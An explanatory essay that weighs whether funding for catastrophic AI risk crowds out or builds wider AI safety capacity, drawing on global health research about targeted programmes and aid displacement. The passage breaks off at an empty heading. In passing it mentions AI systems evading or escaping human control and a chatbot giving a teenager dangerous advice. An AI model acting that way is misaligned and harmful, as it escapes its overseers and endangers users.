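# Do programmes against catastrophic AI risk crowd out or build general AI safety capacity?

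## What is the question, and why look to global health for an answer?

AI safety is work to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Some of it deals only with catastrophes, such as an AI system helping somebody build a biological weapon, or systems permanently escaping human control. Governments, charities and AI companies pay for research on these dangers, and a few legislatures have written laws about them. Other people work on harm that has already happened, such as when an algorithm wrongly accused a family of fraud or a chatbot gave a teenager dangerous advice. For years the two groups have argued over whether the money, staff and attention that go to catastrophes take away from other AI safety work or strengthen it. People in global health have had much the same argument about single-disease programmes for about half a century, and researchers there have measured the effects.

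### The dispute in AI

Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, makes a mild version of the complaint. He told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but the quoted phrase in the title is also his. He wants to talk about jobs, and how governments might steer firms towards AI that helps employees instead of replacing them. He expects that subject to disappear if the public hears only that AI will kill everyone.

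Müller and Spielkamp go further in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group. They say that treating speculative disasters as calculable "redirects attention and resources away from AI's concrete harms today". They argue that even a 1 percent chance of extinction, multiplied by all the generations who would never be born, outweighs any harm limited to people now alive, so anyone who ranks problems this way will put extinction first. They grant that work on speculative disasters and work on present harms could inform each other in theory, but doubt this will happen while influential funders reason this way.

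The objection is weaker against people who expect the catastrophe soon, because they can justify the priority without counting future generations. Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a post that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade is above 10 percent. Marcus (2026) reproduces the post in order to disagree with it in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*.

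The dispute sharpened in 2023. In March an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, whose title refers to a well-known critique of language models, replied that the harms are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. In May more than 100 AI professors, along with company executives, signed a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Many readers called the sentence a distraction.

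Brauner and Chan, two doctoral students who had helped to collect the signatures, replied in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They argued that setting present harms against future ones "makes it needlessly difficult to address common root causes". One such cause is that nobody knows how to build AI that reliably does what its designers intend. They give the example of a system meant to allocate health care by need, which used past spending as a stand-in for need and discriminated against Black patients because less money had gone to them. They think the same fault could lead far more powerful systems to pursue goals at odds with human ones. They also blame competition and weak accountability, which push organisations to deploy systems before checking them. Their remedies include independent audits, which have already exposed bias in facial recognition and might one day catch a system that is evading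 control.

This account of the causes is persuasive, but it does not settle the question of budgets, because two problems can have the same cause and still compete for the same auditors' time.

Two sources argue that general AI safety work also helps against catastrophe. An article on the law and security site Lawfare argues that rules on immediate harms can lay the groundwork for rules on more advanced AI, because lawmakers find it easier to amend a law than to write a new one. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, treats work on present and later risks as complementary, arguing that weakness against present risks can worsen later ones. Whether a programme against catastrophe helps with present harms is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

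Some people no longer treat catastrophic AI risk and present harms as rival causes, at least when they draw up demands. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. It would also require companies to test chatbots for effects on suicidal thinking before release. The signatories include Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a prominent critic of warnings about extinction in 2023, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. But a shared list of demands requires little of its signatories, and it leaves open who would pay for what.

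Researchers cooperate less than the declaration might suggest, but they are also less often in open conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe a struggle between "AI safety" and "AI ethics" over scarce attention and funding. They sorted 3,555 papers from the two fields by how each paper dealt with the other field, and 95.4 percent hardly dealt with it. Only 32 papers attacked the other field's whole approach, and 59 seriously tried to join the two. Yet both fields worry about models that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. The common ground that Brauner and Chan describe exists, but few people have built on it.

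### What the terms mean

A targeted programme has its own money, staff and goals, and addresses one disease or one class of risk. The US President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR) is the largest programme any single country has run against one disease. In AI, the UK's Alignment Project nearly fits this description. Governments, companies and philanthropists fund it to support research on keeping AI systems to the goals people set for them.

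General capacity means the staff, institutions, data and tools that can deal with many problems. A district clinic with a nurse, a laboratory and a steady supply of drugs is a small part of general health capacity. General AI safety capacity is the regulators, researchers, tests, incident reports and legal powers that people can use against many kinds of AI harm. It would include the independent auditors that Brauner and Chan propose.

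A combined approach uses a targeted programme's money to strengthen general functions that the programme also needs. The large health funders Gavi and the Global Fund took a step in this direction when they let some of their money go to functions such as information systems and supply chains, according to a post by the think tank Center for Global Development.

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, large-scale destruction or a lasting loss of human control. New York's RAISE Act, in the version Lawfare discussed, covered disasters that kill more than 100 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Everyday AI harms are those already happening to individuals and groups, such as discrimination, fraud, sexual deepfakes and unsafe chatbot advice. These harms can also be serious. The Dutch tax authority used AI risk profiles to accuse families of benefit fraud, demanded large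 repayments and pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, explain why it is misleading to sort the field into "near-term" and "long-term" issues instead, as writers often do. These labels combine four different things: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are and how extreme they are. An unjust algorithm now in use might entrench an inequality that nobody can later undo, which makes it near-term on one measure and long-term on another. This confusion has affected real debates. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for worrying about superhuman AI, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, although Bostrom's argument never depended on its arriving soon.

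The labels "safety" and "ethics" don't reliably separate work on catastrophic risk from other work either. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten major conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. But of 2,182 safety papers, only 28 were mainly about AI control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters were about looking inside models, attacking them to find faults, or training them to behave as intended, any of which someone worried about fraud or bias might also want. The figure of 28 is surely too low for the whole field, because much safety research appears in preprints and blog posts that never reach conference proceedings. Still, money and doctoral students that go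 to "AI safety" do not necessarily go to work on catastrophic risk.

The same data help to explain crowding out, which is a fall in general capacity below what it would have been without the targeted programme. Ethics research grew from 318 papers to 1,213 during the boom in safety, and stayed between 5 and 7 percent of papers throughout. It was still crowded out if it would have grown faster without the boom, but we can't tell that from a count of papers. When a funder or government spends less on one thing because another funder pays for it or for something else, this form of crowding out is usually called displacement. A spillover is any effect, good or bad, on a problem that the programme was not aimed at.

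Health writers call targeted programmes "vertical", funding for general capacity "horizontal" and the combined approach "diagonal". Lawyers who write about AI instead call a rule "horizontal" if it applies across all sectors, as the European Union's AI Act does, and "vertical" if it governs one sector, such as medical devices. A law against catastrophic AI risk can therefore be horizontal in the legal sense, because it binds developers whatever their product is for, and vertical in the health sense, because it addresses one class of danger.

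### The argument in global health

In 1955 the World Health Organization (WHO) set out to eradicate malaria. The campaign sprayed houses with DDT, and in many countries it used its own workforce, separate from the ordinary health service. It cleared malaria from much of Europe and from parts of Asia and the Americas. Then mosquitoes grew resistant, money ran short, and places without working clinics could not spot new cases and stop the disease from coming back. WHO's member states gave up the goal of early worldwide eradication in 1969. But within a decade, a targeted global programme had ended smallpox, and Roberts, in *Vertical and horizontal funding for health*, cites it as the model for later campaigns against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria.

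On 12 September 1978, a conference at Alma-Ata in Soviet Kazakhstan adopted the founding text of the case for general capacity. It was a declaration on primary health care, meaning basic care close to where people live. The People's Archive of Rural India's *Declaration of Alma-Ata* gives the target that by the year 2000 all peoples should be healthy enough to lead socially and economically productive lives. WHO, which organised the conference with the UN children's fund UNICEF, still describes the declaration as a milestone of twentieth-century public health.

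Julia Walsh and Kenneth Warren replied within about a year. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1979, they argued that complete primary care for everyone was an admirable aim that poor countries could not yet afford. They proposed ranking diseases by the damage each did and by how cheaply doctors could prevent or treat it, then starting with the highest-ranked, using measures such as vaccination and oral rehydration for diarrhoea. They called this interim strategy "selective" primary health care. Supporters of Alma-Ata saw it as a return to targeted programmes under the name of primary health care.

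Funding became far larger after 2000. Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poor countries, began that year, followed by the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria in 2002 and PEPFAR in 2003. By 2007 there was a standard complaint against these programmes. Center for Global Development's *Should All Vertical Programs Just Lie Down?* (2007) quotes the *Financial Times* version, that they "risk diverting attention from, or even undermining" broader health systems. AlgorithmWatch makes a similar complaint about AI, with accountability in place of health systems.

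The 2007 post questions that complaint, since the trouble may have come from the sheer size of the sums for one disease, AIDS, rather than from targeting itself. Experience in Tanzania suggests a third cause, the number of separate projects. Balabanova, McKee and colleagues (2010) report in *What can global health institutions do to help strengthen health systems* that donor projects there grew from a few hundred to several thousand in the late 1990s, before any of the three big funders existed and while total aid barely changed. The government had to write 2,400 reports a quarter.

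According to the post, donors might also have given no money at all without a disease to attach it to, because they respond to particular diseases and patients. Even if they had given untied money, it might not have gone where reformers hoped. In most poor countries, according to the post, domestic politics would probably have steered it towards expensive services for better-off families.

Positions have since softened. In 2006, Jaime Sepúlveda and co-authors drew on their work in Mexico to propose a "diagonal" approach, which would deliver a package of highly cost-effective treatments through the ordinary health system. Balabanova and colleagues cite HIV programmes in Haiti and Rwanda whose new buildings, laboratories and trained staff also improved access to antenatal care, but also a large 2009 review that found little evidence of such gains for national health systems in general. Researchers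 have since compared countries that received PEPFAR money with similar countries that did not, and such comparisons hardly exist yet in AI.

### How far the comparison goes

Funders in both fields earmark money for particular problems. PEPFAR's money was for HIV. OpenAI has offered grants since 2023 specifically for research on the alignment and safety of "superhuman" AI systems, and Müller and Spielkamp cite a figure of $336 million for what the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research. Much of the money in both fields also comes from outside the institutions it might strengthen or weaken. Foreign donors paid for about 80 percent of HIV spending in Rwanda and Tanzania, according to the Center for Global Development, and philanthropic grants for alignment research do not come from a regulator's budget. Skilled people are scarce in both fields as well. A country short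 of nurses cannot quickly train more, and few people can test an advanced AI model for dangerous behaviour. These similarities are enough to make the health findings on money and staff useful for AI safety.

AI catastrophe differs from HIV in that it is a forecast, and a disputed one. HIV was already killing around two million people a year when PEPFAR began. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or some similarly permanent loss of power. Müller and Spielkamp object that such numbers are personal judgements about something without precedent, not observed frequencies. They are right, but a government deciding whether to prepare has nothing firmer to go on. A health ministry could weigh any damage that PEPFAR did to other services against the number of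 patients alive on treatment. A programme against AI catastrophe has no such count, so its spillovers may be the only effects that anyone can measure for a long time. The most similar health programmes are probably those that prepare for rare epidemics.

The other large difference is that AI developers build the systems that might cause the catastrophe, whereas nobody manufactures HIV. The developers also employ many of the specialists who study the risk, including Hubinger, and fund part of the research. Brauner and Chan warned that this funding could change with the market, and wanted much more public money for groups outside industry. Müller and Spielkamp suspect the companies' motives, because paying for research on a distant disaster makes a company look responsible without hurting its present business, while accountability for present harms would hurt it. Alexander rejects the idea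 that the warnings are a ploy. He writes that experts with no tie to the big companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders said the same things before they had companies to promote. That is a good answer to doubts about sincerity, but it has no bearing on crowding out, because a sincere warning can draw money and staff away from other work as easily as a cynical one. The health record offers little guidance on funders who also create the risk, since the governments that paid for AIDS clinics were not spreading the virus.

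## How can a targeted programme weaken or strengthen general capacity?

A targeted programme can affect general capacity through money, people, attention, and shared tools or institutions. Each can weaken or strengthen it, depending largely on whether the resource is fixed or can grow. If a country has 100 nurses and can't train more, every nurse who joins an AIDS programme leaves another job. If it can, and the programme pays to train 20 new ones, other clinics may end up with more staff than without the programme.

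### Money

A donor with a fixed health budget who spends more on AIDS must spend less on other health problems. A government whose HIV clinics are paid for by foreign donors may also move its own money elsewhere, and the effect on general capacity depends on whether it spends that money on, say, rural clinics or roads. In *The impact of official development assistance for health on health outcomes*, Chagoma, Sweeney and colleagues (2025) reviewed 61 studies and noted that such shifts can leave people better off if the money does more good in its new use.

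A programme can also bring in money that nobody would otherwise have given. Yu, Souteyrand and colleagues (2008), in *Investment in HIV/AIDS programs*, put AIDS funding at $260 million in 1996 and just under $10 billion in 2007. Donors' commitments for all health problems together totalled only $2.7 billion in the early 1990s, according to the Center for Global Development's *Is Donor Spending on AIDS a "Gross Misallocation of Resources"?* (2008). So most of the AIDS money can't have come out of existing health aid, though some of it may have come from increases that donors would otherwise have made for other illnesses.

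Whether funding for one problem displaces funding for another also depends on whether donors see the two as connected. Lordan, Tang and Carmignani, in *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?*, found that HIV money displaced aid for malaria and general health services but not for tuberculosis. They attribute the exception to donors funding HIV and tuberculosis together, because people with HIV are much more likely to fall ill with tuberculosis.

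AI funders differ in the same way. If a foundation with a fixed budget for AI policy pays for work on extinction risk, it has less left for work on fraud. But a donor who funds AI work only out of fear of extinction would not have paid for work on fraud anyway.

### People

Training skilled people usually takes longer than raising money. In 2007 Mali ran a campaign against five neglected tropical diseases. Volunteers handed out drugs in the villages, and nurses from local health centres trained and supervised them. In *Interactions between Global Health Initiatives and Country Health Systems*, Cavalli, Bamba and colleagues (2010) followed the work at 16 of these centres. At most of them routine care shrank or stopped, because the head nurse was away and nobody took over. Training and supervision alone took each head nurse ten working days, and their allowances came to 46 percent of a month's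 salary.

Two of the 16 centres kept their ordinary services going and also gained from the campaign. One nurse passed the training on to colleagues, and another used the sessions with volunteers to discuss other illnesses. Both centres had an experienced head nurse and no vacant posts. One observer collected this evidence over two weeks, so it can't show how common either outcome was. But she visited districts with good records, and worse-staffed districts probably coped less well.

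Ten days away matter mainly because this is not the only campaign. In one Malian district in 2006, head nurses were absent for 54 percent of working days, and campaigns and training for targeted programmes accounted for half of those days.

Programmes can also hire people away permanently. Yu and colleagues cite a report that doctors at non-governmental organisations in Rwanda earned six times as much as doctors in public service. They also give examples of the opposite effect. In Malawi, HIV treatment saved the lives of at least 250 of 1,022 health workers within a year, and those workers went on treating patients. In Kenya, foreign funders agreed to pay more than 2,000 additional health workers until the government could take over. Yu and colleagues, some of whom worked in WHO's HIV department, judge the effects mostly positive but say there is little hard evidence. *The roles and involvement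 of global health partners in the health workforce* (Nove, Ajuebor and colleagues, 2023) also reports mixed effects, with better training and retention in some places and distorted pay in others.

Whether a targeted programme weakens general capacity depends on where its recruits come from and how quickly they can be replaced. An AI programme that hires a virologist to study biological risk takes nobody from the small group who audit welfare algorithms, but hiring one of those auditors shrinks the group, at least until somebody trains a replacement.

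### Attention

Ministers and parliaments have limited time, so if catastrophic AI risk takes up too much of it, they have to put off work on other harms. Similarly, a health worker busy with a campaign can overlook patients' other needs. In Mali, children with abscesses or injuries stood in the queue for the campaign's drugs, and the staff did not pick them out for care.

But the total attention a subject gets can grow. Shiffman, in *HIV/AIDS and the rest of the global health agenda*, suggested in 2006 that the priority given to HIV "may have galvanized commitment" to other health problems. Somebody who first hears of a country's clinics because of AIDS may then ask why women there die in childbirth. Likewise, a legislator who takes on an adviser because of a warning about extinction from AI can also ask that adviser about hiring algorithms.

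Mollick assumes a fixed amount of attention when he complains that talk of doom is taking all of it. The amount is nearly fixed for a front page or a legislative calendar over a few months, but less so over ten years, when newspapers can add reporters and parliaments can add committees. Attention to catastrophic risk is therefore more likely to crowd out other work in the short run. In the long run, it helps that work only if people's interest spreads from one danger to AI safety in general.

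### Shared tools and institutions

Some resources can serve another user with almost no extra money or effort. Unlike a truck, a test method can be used by ten regulators at once. For a method, a database or a legal power, supply therefore matters less than whether other people are allowed to use it and whether it suits their problem.

In Malawi, disease-control programmes built their own system for buying and distributing drugs, and according to Yu and colleagues the national health service later took it over. Many other countries kept separate systems. HIV drugs arrived through one, while contraceptives and drugs for childbirth emergencies came through the government's system and often ran out.

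Mali's campaign also built little that others could use. It rented trucks because the funders would not buy them, and its budget did not cover more storage for the national drug supply. It introduced more than 20 new forms. It gave out the antibiotic azithromycin free, but trachoma patients who came to a health centre outside campaign days could not get it and had to pay for an ointment.

A targeted programme can improve an institution's tools while dividing its work. Rahi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2021), in *India can consider integration of three eliminable disease control programmes*, credit targeted programmes with improving disease surveillance and laboratory quality control. But in India the same village health workers had separate training and reporting for malaria, kala-azar and lymphatic filariasis. Merging the programmes may meet resistance, because an organisation that donors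 pay to spray houses has a reason to continue even if spraying no longer works well.

An AI incident reporting office could probably use the same staff and software to handle reports of a near-disaster and of a wave of fraud. Whether it does depends on which reports the law allows it to accept.

### When only one task is measured

The monitors of Mali's campaign counted the people and places that had received drugs. Cavalli and colleagues saw problems such as wrong doses and unrecorded side effects at 14 of the 16 centres, but none of these problems appeared in the campaign's figures.

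*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a general economic explanation of why this happens. It considers a worker with two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. One example is a teacher whose pupils take tests in basic skills but not in curiosity or creative thinking. On a fixed wage, the teacher will do a reasonable amount of work and divide it as the school asks. If the school adds a bonus for test scores, and an hour on either task is equally tiring, she moves all her effort to the tests. So when the unmeasured task is essential, the best bonus is zero, even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

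Often the two tasks compete only in part. If the measure is accurate and the worker still does some of both, their result comes down to this:

best bonus = value of measured work − (value of unmeasured work × unmeasured work lost per unit of measured work)

Each value is the value of doing a little more of that kind of work. If the measured task makes the other one easier, the loss becomes a gain and the best bonus goes up. A midwife who tests pregnant women for HIV may also examine them, so rewarding her for the tests can improve ordinary care. But a nurse who leaves the clinic to supervise a campaign can't see patients there.

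To avoid bad incentives, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest weakening rewards, or giving the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. A targeted programme with its own workforce follows the second suggestion, so nurses in general clinics can ignore its targets. But if the country has no spare nurses, the programme has to take them from the clinics, which makes the staff shortage there worse.

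The Global Fund takes the combined approach instead. According to *Making Performance-Based Funding Work for Health*, it pays for results against three diseases but lets countries spend some of the money on the wider health sector. That permission probably does little to offset the incentive to focus on the three diseases if the next payment depends only on disease results.

For AI, it isn't obvious which task would get more effort. Nobody can count averted catastrophes, but laboratories can score a model on whether it helps with a biological weapon, and regulators can count complaints about chatbots. Effort will tend to go towards whichever measure funders or regulators require. A targeted programme may also make the models themselves worse in some respects. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) describes safety, fairness and privacy as at odds, so a developer judged on one may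 let another get worse.

### A rough account per dollar

The effects can be put into one sum, for each dollar that a targeted programme spends:

net effect = (share spent on shared functions × share of that usable by others) + new money attracted − money withdrawn − value of staff lost

Shared functions include laboratories, training and data systems. "New money attracted" is money for general capacity that arrives because of the programme, and "money withdrawn" is what funders of general capacity take away because of it. Attention has no separate term because it mostly acts by attracting or driving away money and staff.

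Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme spends 30 cents of each dollar on shared functions and that others can use half of what this buys. The programme attracts 10 cents of new money, other funders withdraw 20 cents, and the staff it hires were worth 15 cents to the places they left:

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.10 − 0.20 − 0.15 = −0.10

General capacity loses 10 cents for every dollar the programme spends. If the programme instead hires from outside the field, cutting the staff loss to 3 cents, general capacity gains 2 cents per dollar. The programme could achieve the same gain without changing whom it hires by making 90 percent of its shared spending usable by others. With numbers like these, fairly small design choices determine whether the programme helps or harms general capacity.

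Mali's campaign planned to spend about $12 million over five years, excluding the drugs, with 10 percent for strengthening institutions. Most of this 10 percent went on equipment and staff for the campaign itself. Even if half of this had also been useful outside the campaign, the gain in general capacity would have been 5 cents per dollar, to be weighed against the nurses' absences. Training took another 26 percent of the budget, but several participants said that it repeated earlier sessions.

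Budget labels are therefore a poor guide to the first two terms. Marchal, Cavalli and Kegels (2009), in *Global Health Actors Claim To Support Health System Strengthening*, complain that funders can attach the phrase "health system strengthening" to almost any activity. Yu and colleagues report that nearly $640 million of PEPFAR's money went to strengthening systems in 2007, but that figure does not show how much of it other services could use.

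The sum also leaves out what the programme achieves against its own target and any relief this brings others. Before HIV treatment reached sub-Saharan Africa, people with AIDS filled half of all medical hospital beds there, so treating them could free beds for other patients. A programme against AI catastrophe can't relieve regulators in this way, because no such catastrophe is taking up their time yet.

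### Shares, amounts and the missing comparison

Donors' commitments to health problems other than AIDS tripled between 1992–3 and 2003–5, although support for family planning shrank. The share for these other problems fell from about 95 percent to about 70 percent, because the share for AIDS rose from about 5 percent to about 30 percent. Critics of targeted programmes often point to a falling share like this one, but total health commitments grew from $2.7 billion to $11.1 billion, according to the Center for Global Development, so the amount for other problems rose from about $2.6 billion to about $7.8 billion.

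*‘Show me the money’* (Carroll, Ruzgar and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder case. The share of US health aid that went to health systems fell from 34 percent in 2000 to 4 percent in 2007, while total US health aid rose from $1.5 billion to $8.3 billion. The amount going to health systems therefore fell by about a third, from roughly $510 million to $330 million, though it showed no significant trend between 1995 and 2019. Carroll and colleagues accept that the HIV money may have been additional, but still write that the focus on HIV seems to have displaced aid for health systems, which their figures can't establish.

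Funding amounts don't settle the question either, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the programme. The Center for Global Development pointed out that other health aid might have grown faster if AIDS had not absorbed the money, or more slowly without the interest in global health that AIDS aroused. Similarly, the number of AI ethics papers is growing, but it might have grown faster or more slowly without programmes against catastrophic AI risk.

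Researchers therefore need to estimate what would have happened without the programme. A common method, difference-in-differences, compares the change over time in places with a programme to the change in places without it. If clinic visits rose by 5 percent in the first group and by 8 percent in the second, the estimated effect is a loss of 3 percentage points. The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same pace, which researchers usually check by looking at the years before the programme began. This check matters because donors don't choose countries at random, as Chagoma and colleagues stress.

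When almost every country receives some of the money, researchers can compare each country with itself over time. Lordan and colleagues asked whether a country that got more HIV money than usual, after adjusting for worldwide changes that year, then got less than usual for other health problems. This method is much better than comparing shares. But if the AIDS boom led donors to cut general health aid everywhere in the same year, that adjustment would hide most of the damage.

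Researchers could compare universities or regulators that received money for work on catastrophic risk with similar ones that did not. The effect of the public warnings about extinction is much harder to isolate, because they reached almost every country within a few months in 2023, leaving hardly any country for comparison.

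## Does money for a targeted programme replace other money?

Health economists know far more about governments cutting their own health spending when aid arrives than about donors moving money between causes. Donors moving money probably matters more for AI, because foundations in that field give mostly to research groups and charities, not to governments.

### Governments that receive aid

If a donor gives $100 million for clinics and the finance ministry moves $60 million of its own from health to roads, the health budget grows by only $40 million. Economists call aid "fungible" when a government can do this.

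Lu, Schneider and colleagues (2010), in *Public financing of health in developing countries*, tested whether governments that received more health aid spent less of their own money on health. They calculated each government's own spending by subtracting aid from its total health spending between 1995 and 2006. Their two statistical models, which used data from WHO and the International Monetary Fund, accounted for national income, debt relief, HIV prevalence and the overall size of the government. They estimated that for every dollar of aid a government received, it withdrew between 43 cents and $1.14 of its own health spending. At the top of that range, aid would leave the health budget smaller than it would be without aid. But where non-governmental organisations received most of the aid, governments' own health spending appeared to rise.

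Low-income governments doubled their own health spending over the period, to $18 billion in 2006. The estimate implies that they would have raised it faster without the aid.

David Roodman, who had written software for this kind of analysis, objected when the study came out. In the Center for Global Development's *Squishy Findings on Aid Fungibility* (2010), he pointed out that donors may send more aid to countries whose governments spend little on health. That would produce the same figures even if the aid had not caused the low spending. Lu and colleagues knew of this problem and tried to remove it with a technique that, roughly, predicts a country's aid this year from its aid in earlier years. The technique assumes that earlier aid affects today's health budget only through today's aid. Researchers have a standard test of that assumption, but it becomes too easy to pass when they use many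 such predictors at once.

Roodman got the data and code in January 2012. When he cut the number of predictors, the check began to fail, as he reported in the Center for Global Development's *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (2012). He accepted that the correlation might well be real, and disputed only that anyone had shown its cause. He added that if health aid were completely fungible, PEPFAR would not have put a single person on HIV treatment, which nobody believes. This is a good argument against complete fungibility, but it is less reassuring about general capacity, because a government can leave HIV drug funding intact and cut spending on its rural clinics.

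In June 2012, Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid retracted another critique, which had gone further (Batniji and Bendavid 2012, *Retraction*). Their reanalysis, published that May, had concluded that outliers and questionable data strongly influenced the result. They had meant to compare each country with itself over time, but the table they printed came from a model that did not. When they ran the intended model, they found an effect about as large as the original one. The retracted essay is therefore not evidence that displacement was a statistical accident.

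Batniji and Bendavid returned to the subject in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement* (2013). They accept that the average association is strong but stress how much it varies. Some countries cut their own health spending as aid rose, while others maintained or raised it. They cite a study of Rwanda, Honduras and Thailand in which governments appeared to spend more of their own money on HIV as donors did. They suggest that a government can most easily withdraw its money when aid is untargeted or pays for something the government already funded. If so, a programme that adds a new service should displace less government money than one that takes over an existing service.

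There is some evidence against their suggestion about untargeted aid. Some donors pool their money to support a single national health plan, which gives the government more freedom over how to spend it. Sweeney and co-authors tested whether this makes displacement worse and found that it seemed to reduce it. Perhaps donors who share a plan with the ministry can more easily see how much the government itself is contributing.

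Lu's group also defended its result in *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed* (Murray, Dieleman and colleagues, 2013), with a central estimate that 46 cents were withdrawn for each dollar of aid (95 percent interval 24 to 67 cents). They concede that nobody knows where the money went, because very few countries report their spending by sector to the International Monetary Fund. The money may still have done some good. Batniji and Bendavid cite a study of aid in all sectors, which found that displaced aid did no worse than other aid for economic growth or infant survival.

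### When the aid goes away

All these estimates relied on the assumption that governments put back as much of their own money when aid falls by a dollar as they withdraw when it rises by a dollar. Dieleman and Hanlon (2013), in *Measuring the displacement and replacement of government health expenditure*, dropped that assumption. They followed 119 countries for 16 years and estimated separate effects for rises and falls in aid. When aid rose by a dollar, governments withdrew 62 cents of their own money. When aid fell by a dollar, the change in government spending was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

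In an earlier version covering 132 countries, *Three Essays on Government Health Expenditure* (Dieleman 2013), the figure for rising aid is almost the same, and governments restore 27 cents of their own health spending for each dollar of aid lost. The table applies those two rates to a hypothetical country that has a health budget of $500 million, receives $100 million in aid and later loses that aid.

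| | Government's own money | Aid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the aid | $500 million | $0 | $500 million |
| During the aid | $438 million | $100 million | $538 million |
| After the aid | $465 million | $0 | $465 million |

The country ends up with $35 million less for health than it had before any donor arrived. If the government returned money at the same rate as it withdrew it, the last row would match the first. Dieleman's explanation is that a government can easily share out a windfall, but to restore the health budget it has to take money from schools or roads that have come to rely on it. If a donor's payments repeatedly rose and fell, the country would lose more health funding with each cycle.

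A good record while the money lasts is therefore not enough, because a targeted programme could add to general capacity for ten years and still leave it smaller when the funding ends. Since the 2025 cuts to foreign aid, many health ministries have been in the position described in the last row of the table.

The evidence for the asymmetry is weaker than it looks in the table. In the published study, the interval for falling aid runs from −67 cents to $1.17, which easily includes full replacement. In the earlier version, if the two rates were equal, a gap as large as the one observed would still appear by chance about one time in ten. It is therefore safer to say that nobody has detected replacement than that governments do not replace the money. The totals are even less certain. Dieleman and Hanlon calculate that displacement cost health budgets $152.8 billion between 1995 and 2010, while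 the earlier version estimated $46.7 billion using nearly the same rate per dollar.

This whole line of research also has a data problem, because nobody observes a government's own health spending directly. Researchers estimate it by subtracting aid from total government health spending, so any error in the aid figure produces an opposite error in the estimate. Suppose a database lists $10 million as aid to a government, but the money never passed through the government's accounts. After the subtraction, the government seems to have spent $10 million less of its own money than it did, which looks exactly like displacement. The economist Nicolas Van de Sijpe separated aid inside government budgets from aid outside them and found that governments withdrew only about 16 cents per dollar, according to Dieleman. Dieleman, Graves and Hanlon replied in *The fungibility of health aid* that the distinction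 was a valid contribution. They added 23 countries and four years of data, allowed for the error in two ways, and still found significant displacement.

The newest study, *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* (Federspiel and Borghi, 2026), also finds a small effect, using data from 105 countries from 2005 to 2019. A 1 percent rise in health aid through the government was followed the next year by a 0.026 percent fall in the government's own health spending, both measured relative to national income. At the sample's average levels of aid and spending, that is roughly 16 cents less for each dollar of aid. The effect disappeared when everything was measured per person instead. Aid through charities and private bodies had no detectable effect on government spending. Patients also paid slightly less out of pocket when either kind of aid rose, although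 this result was fragile too.

Dieleman lists seven earlier studies of health-related aid and government health budgets. Three found no effect distinguishable from zero, and the other four found that governments withdrew between 16 and 61 cents per dollar of aid. Together with his own work and the 2026 study, these make it seem likely that governments withdraw some of their own money when aid comes through their accounts, and unlikely that they withdraw most of it everywhere. Batniji and Bendavid note that this is common. When the US federal government gives money to states, or states give it to towns, the recipients withdraw between 10 and 75 cents per dollar.

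Federspiel and Borghi advise donors against going around governments altogether, because aid that bypasses the ministry can duplicate services and undermine the country's own plans.

### Donors who choose between causes

Governments may withdraw money partly because donors' interests change. *Should we worry about fungibility of health aid?* argues that when donors shift from infrastructure to health, a government's most sensible response is to move its own money from health to infrastructure. On this view, a drop in government health spending that looks like bad behaviour by the health ministry may be the finance ministry filling the gap donors left in infrastructure.

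It is hard to show that donors left such gaps because of AIDS. Shiffman compared donors' commitments to different health problems from 1992 to 2005. According to Lordan and colleagues' summary of his work on the subject, he concluded that AIDS may have caused funding for health systems and for population programmes, such as family planning, to stagnate, but may also have helped some other priorities.

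To go beyond trends like these, Lordan and colleagues followed 44 countries from 1991 to 2007. All of them had malaria, tuberculosis, a substantial number of HIV deaths and a weak health system, so donors had a reason to fund any of the four. The study found that a 1 percent rise in a country's HIV aid went with a 0.09 percent fall in its aid for the general health sector in the same year. This is a small loss, since a country whose HIV aid doubled would lose about 6 percent of its health-sector aid. The study detected no loss of tuberculosis aid and found no sign that HIV money for one country came out of other countries' aid for other diseases.

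The estimated effect on malaria aid is much larger, and implausibly so. The study estimates that a 1 percent rise in a country's HIV aid cut its malaria aid by 11 percent the following year, which means a 10 percent rise would cut it by nearly two-thirds. HIV aid multiplied many times over in this period, so malaria programmes in the countries that gained most would have almost disappeared. Something in the model or its units is probably wrong, and this estimate is not enough to support the study's warning that malaria was the biggest loser. Lordan and colleagues detected no displacement of other aid in countries where no more than 1 percent of adults had HIV, though smaller samples also make an effect harder to detect.

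### Who pays for AI safety

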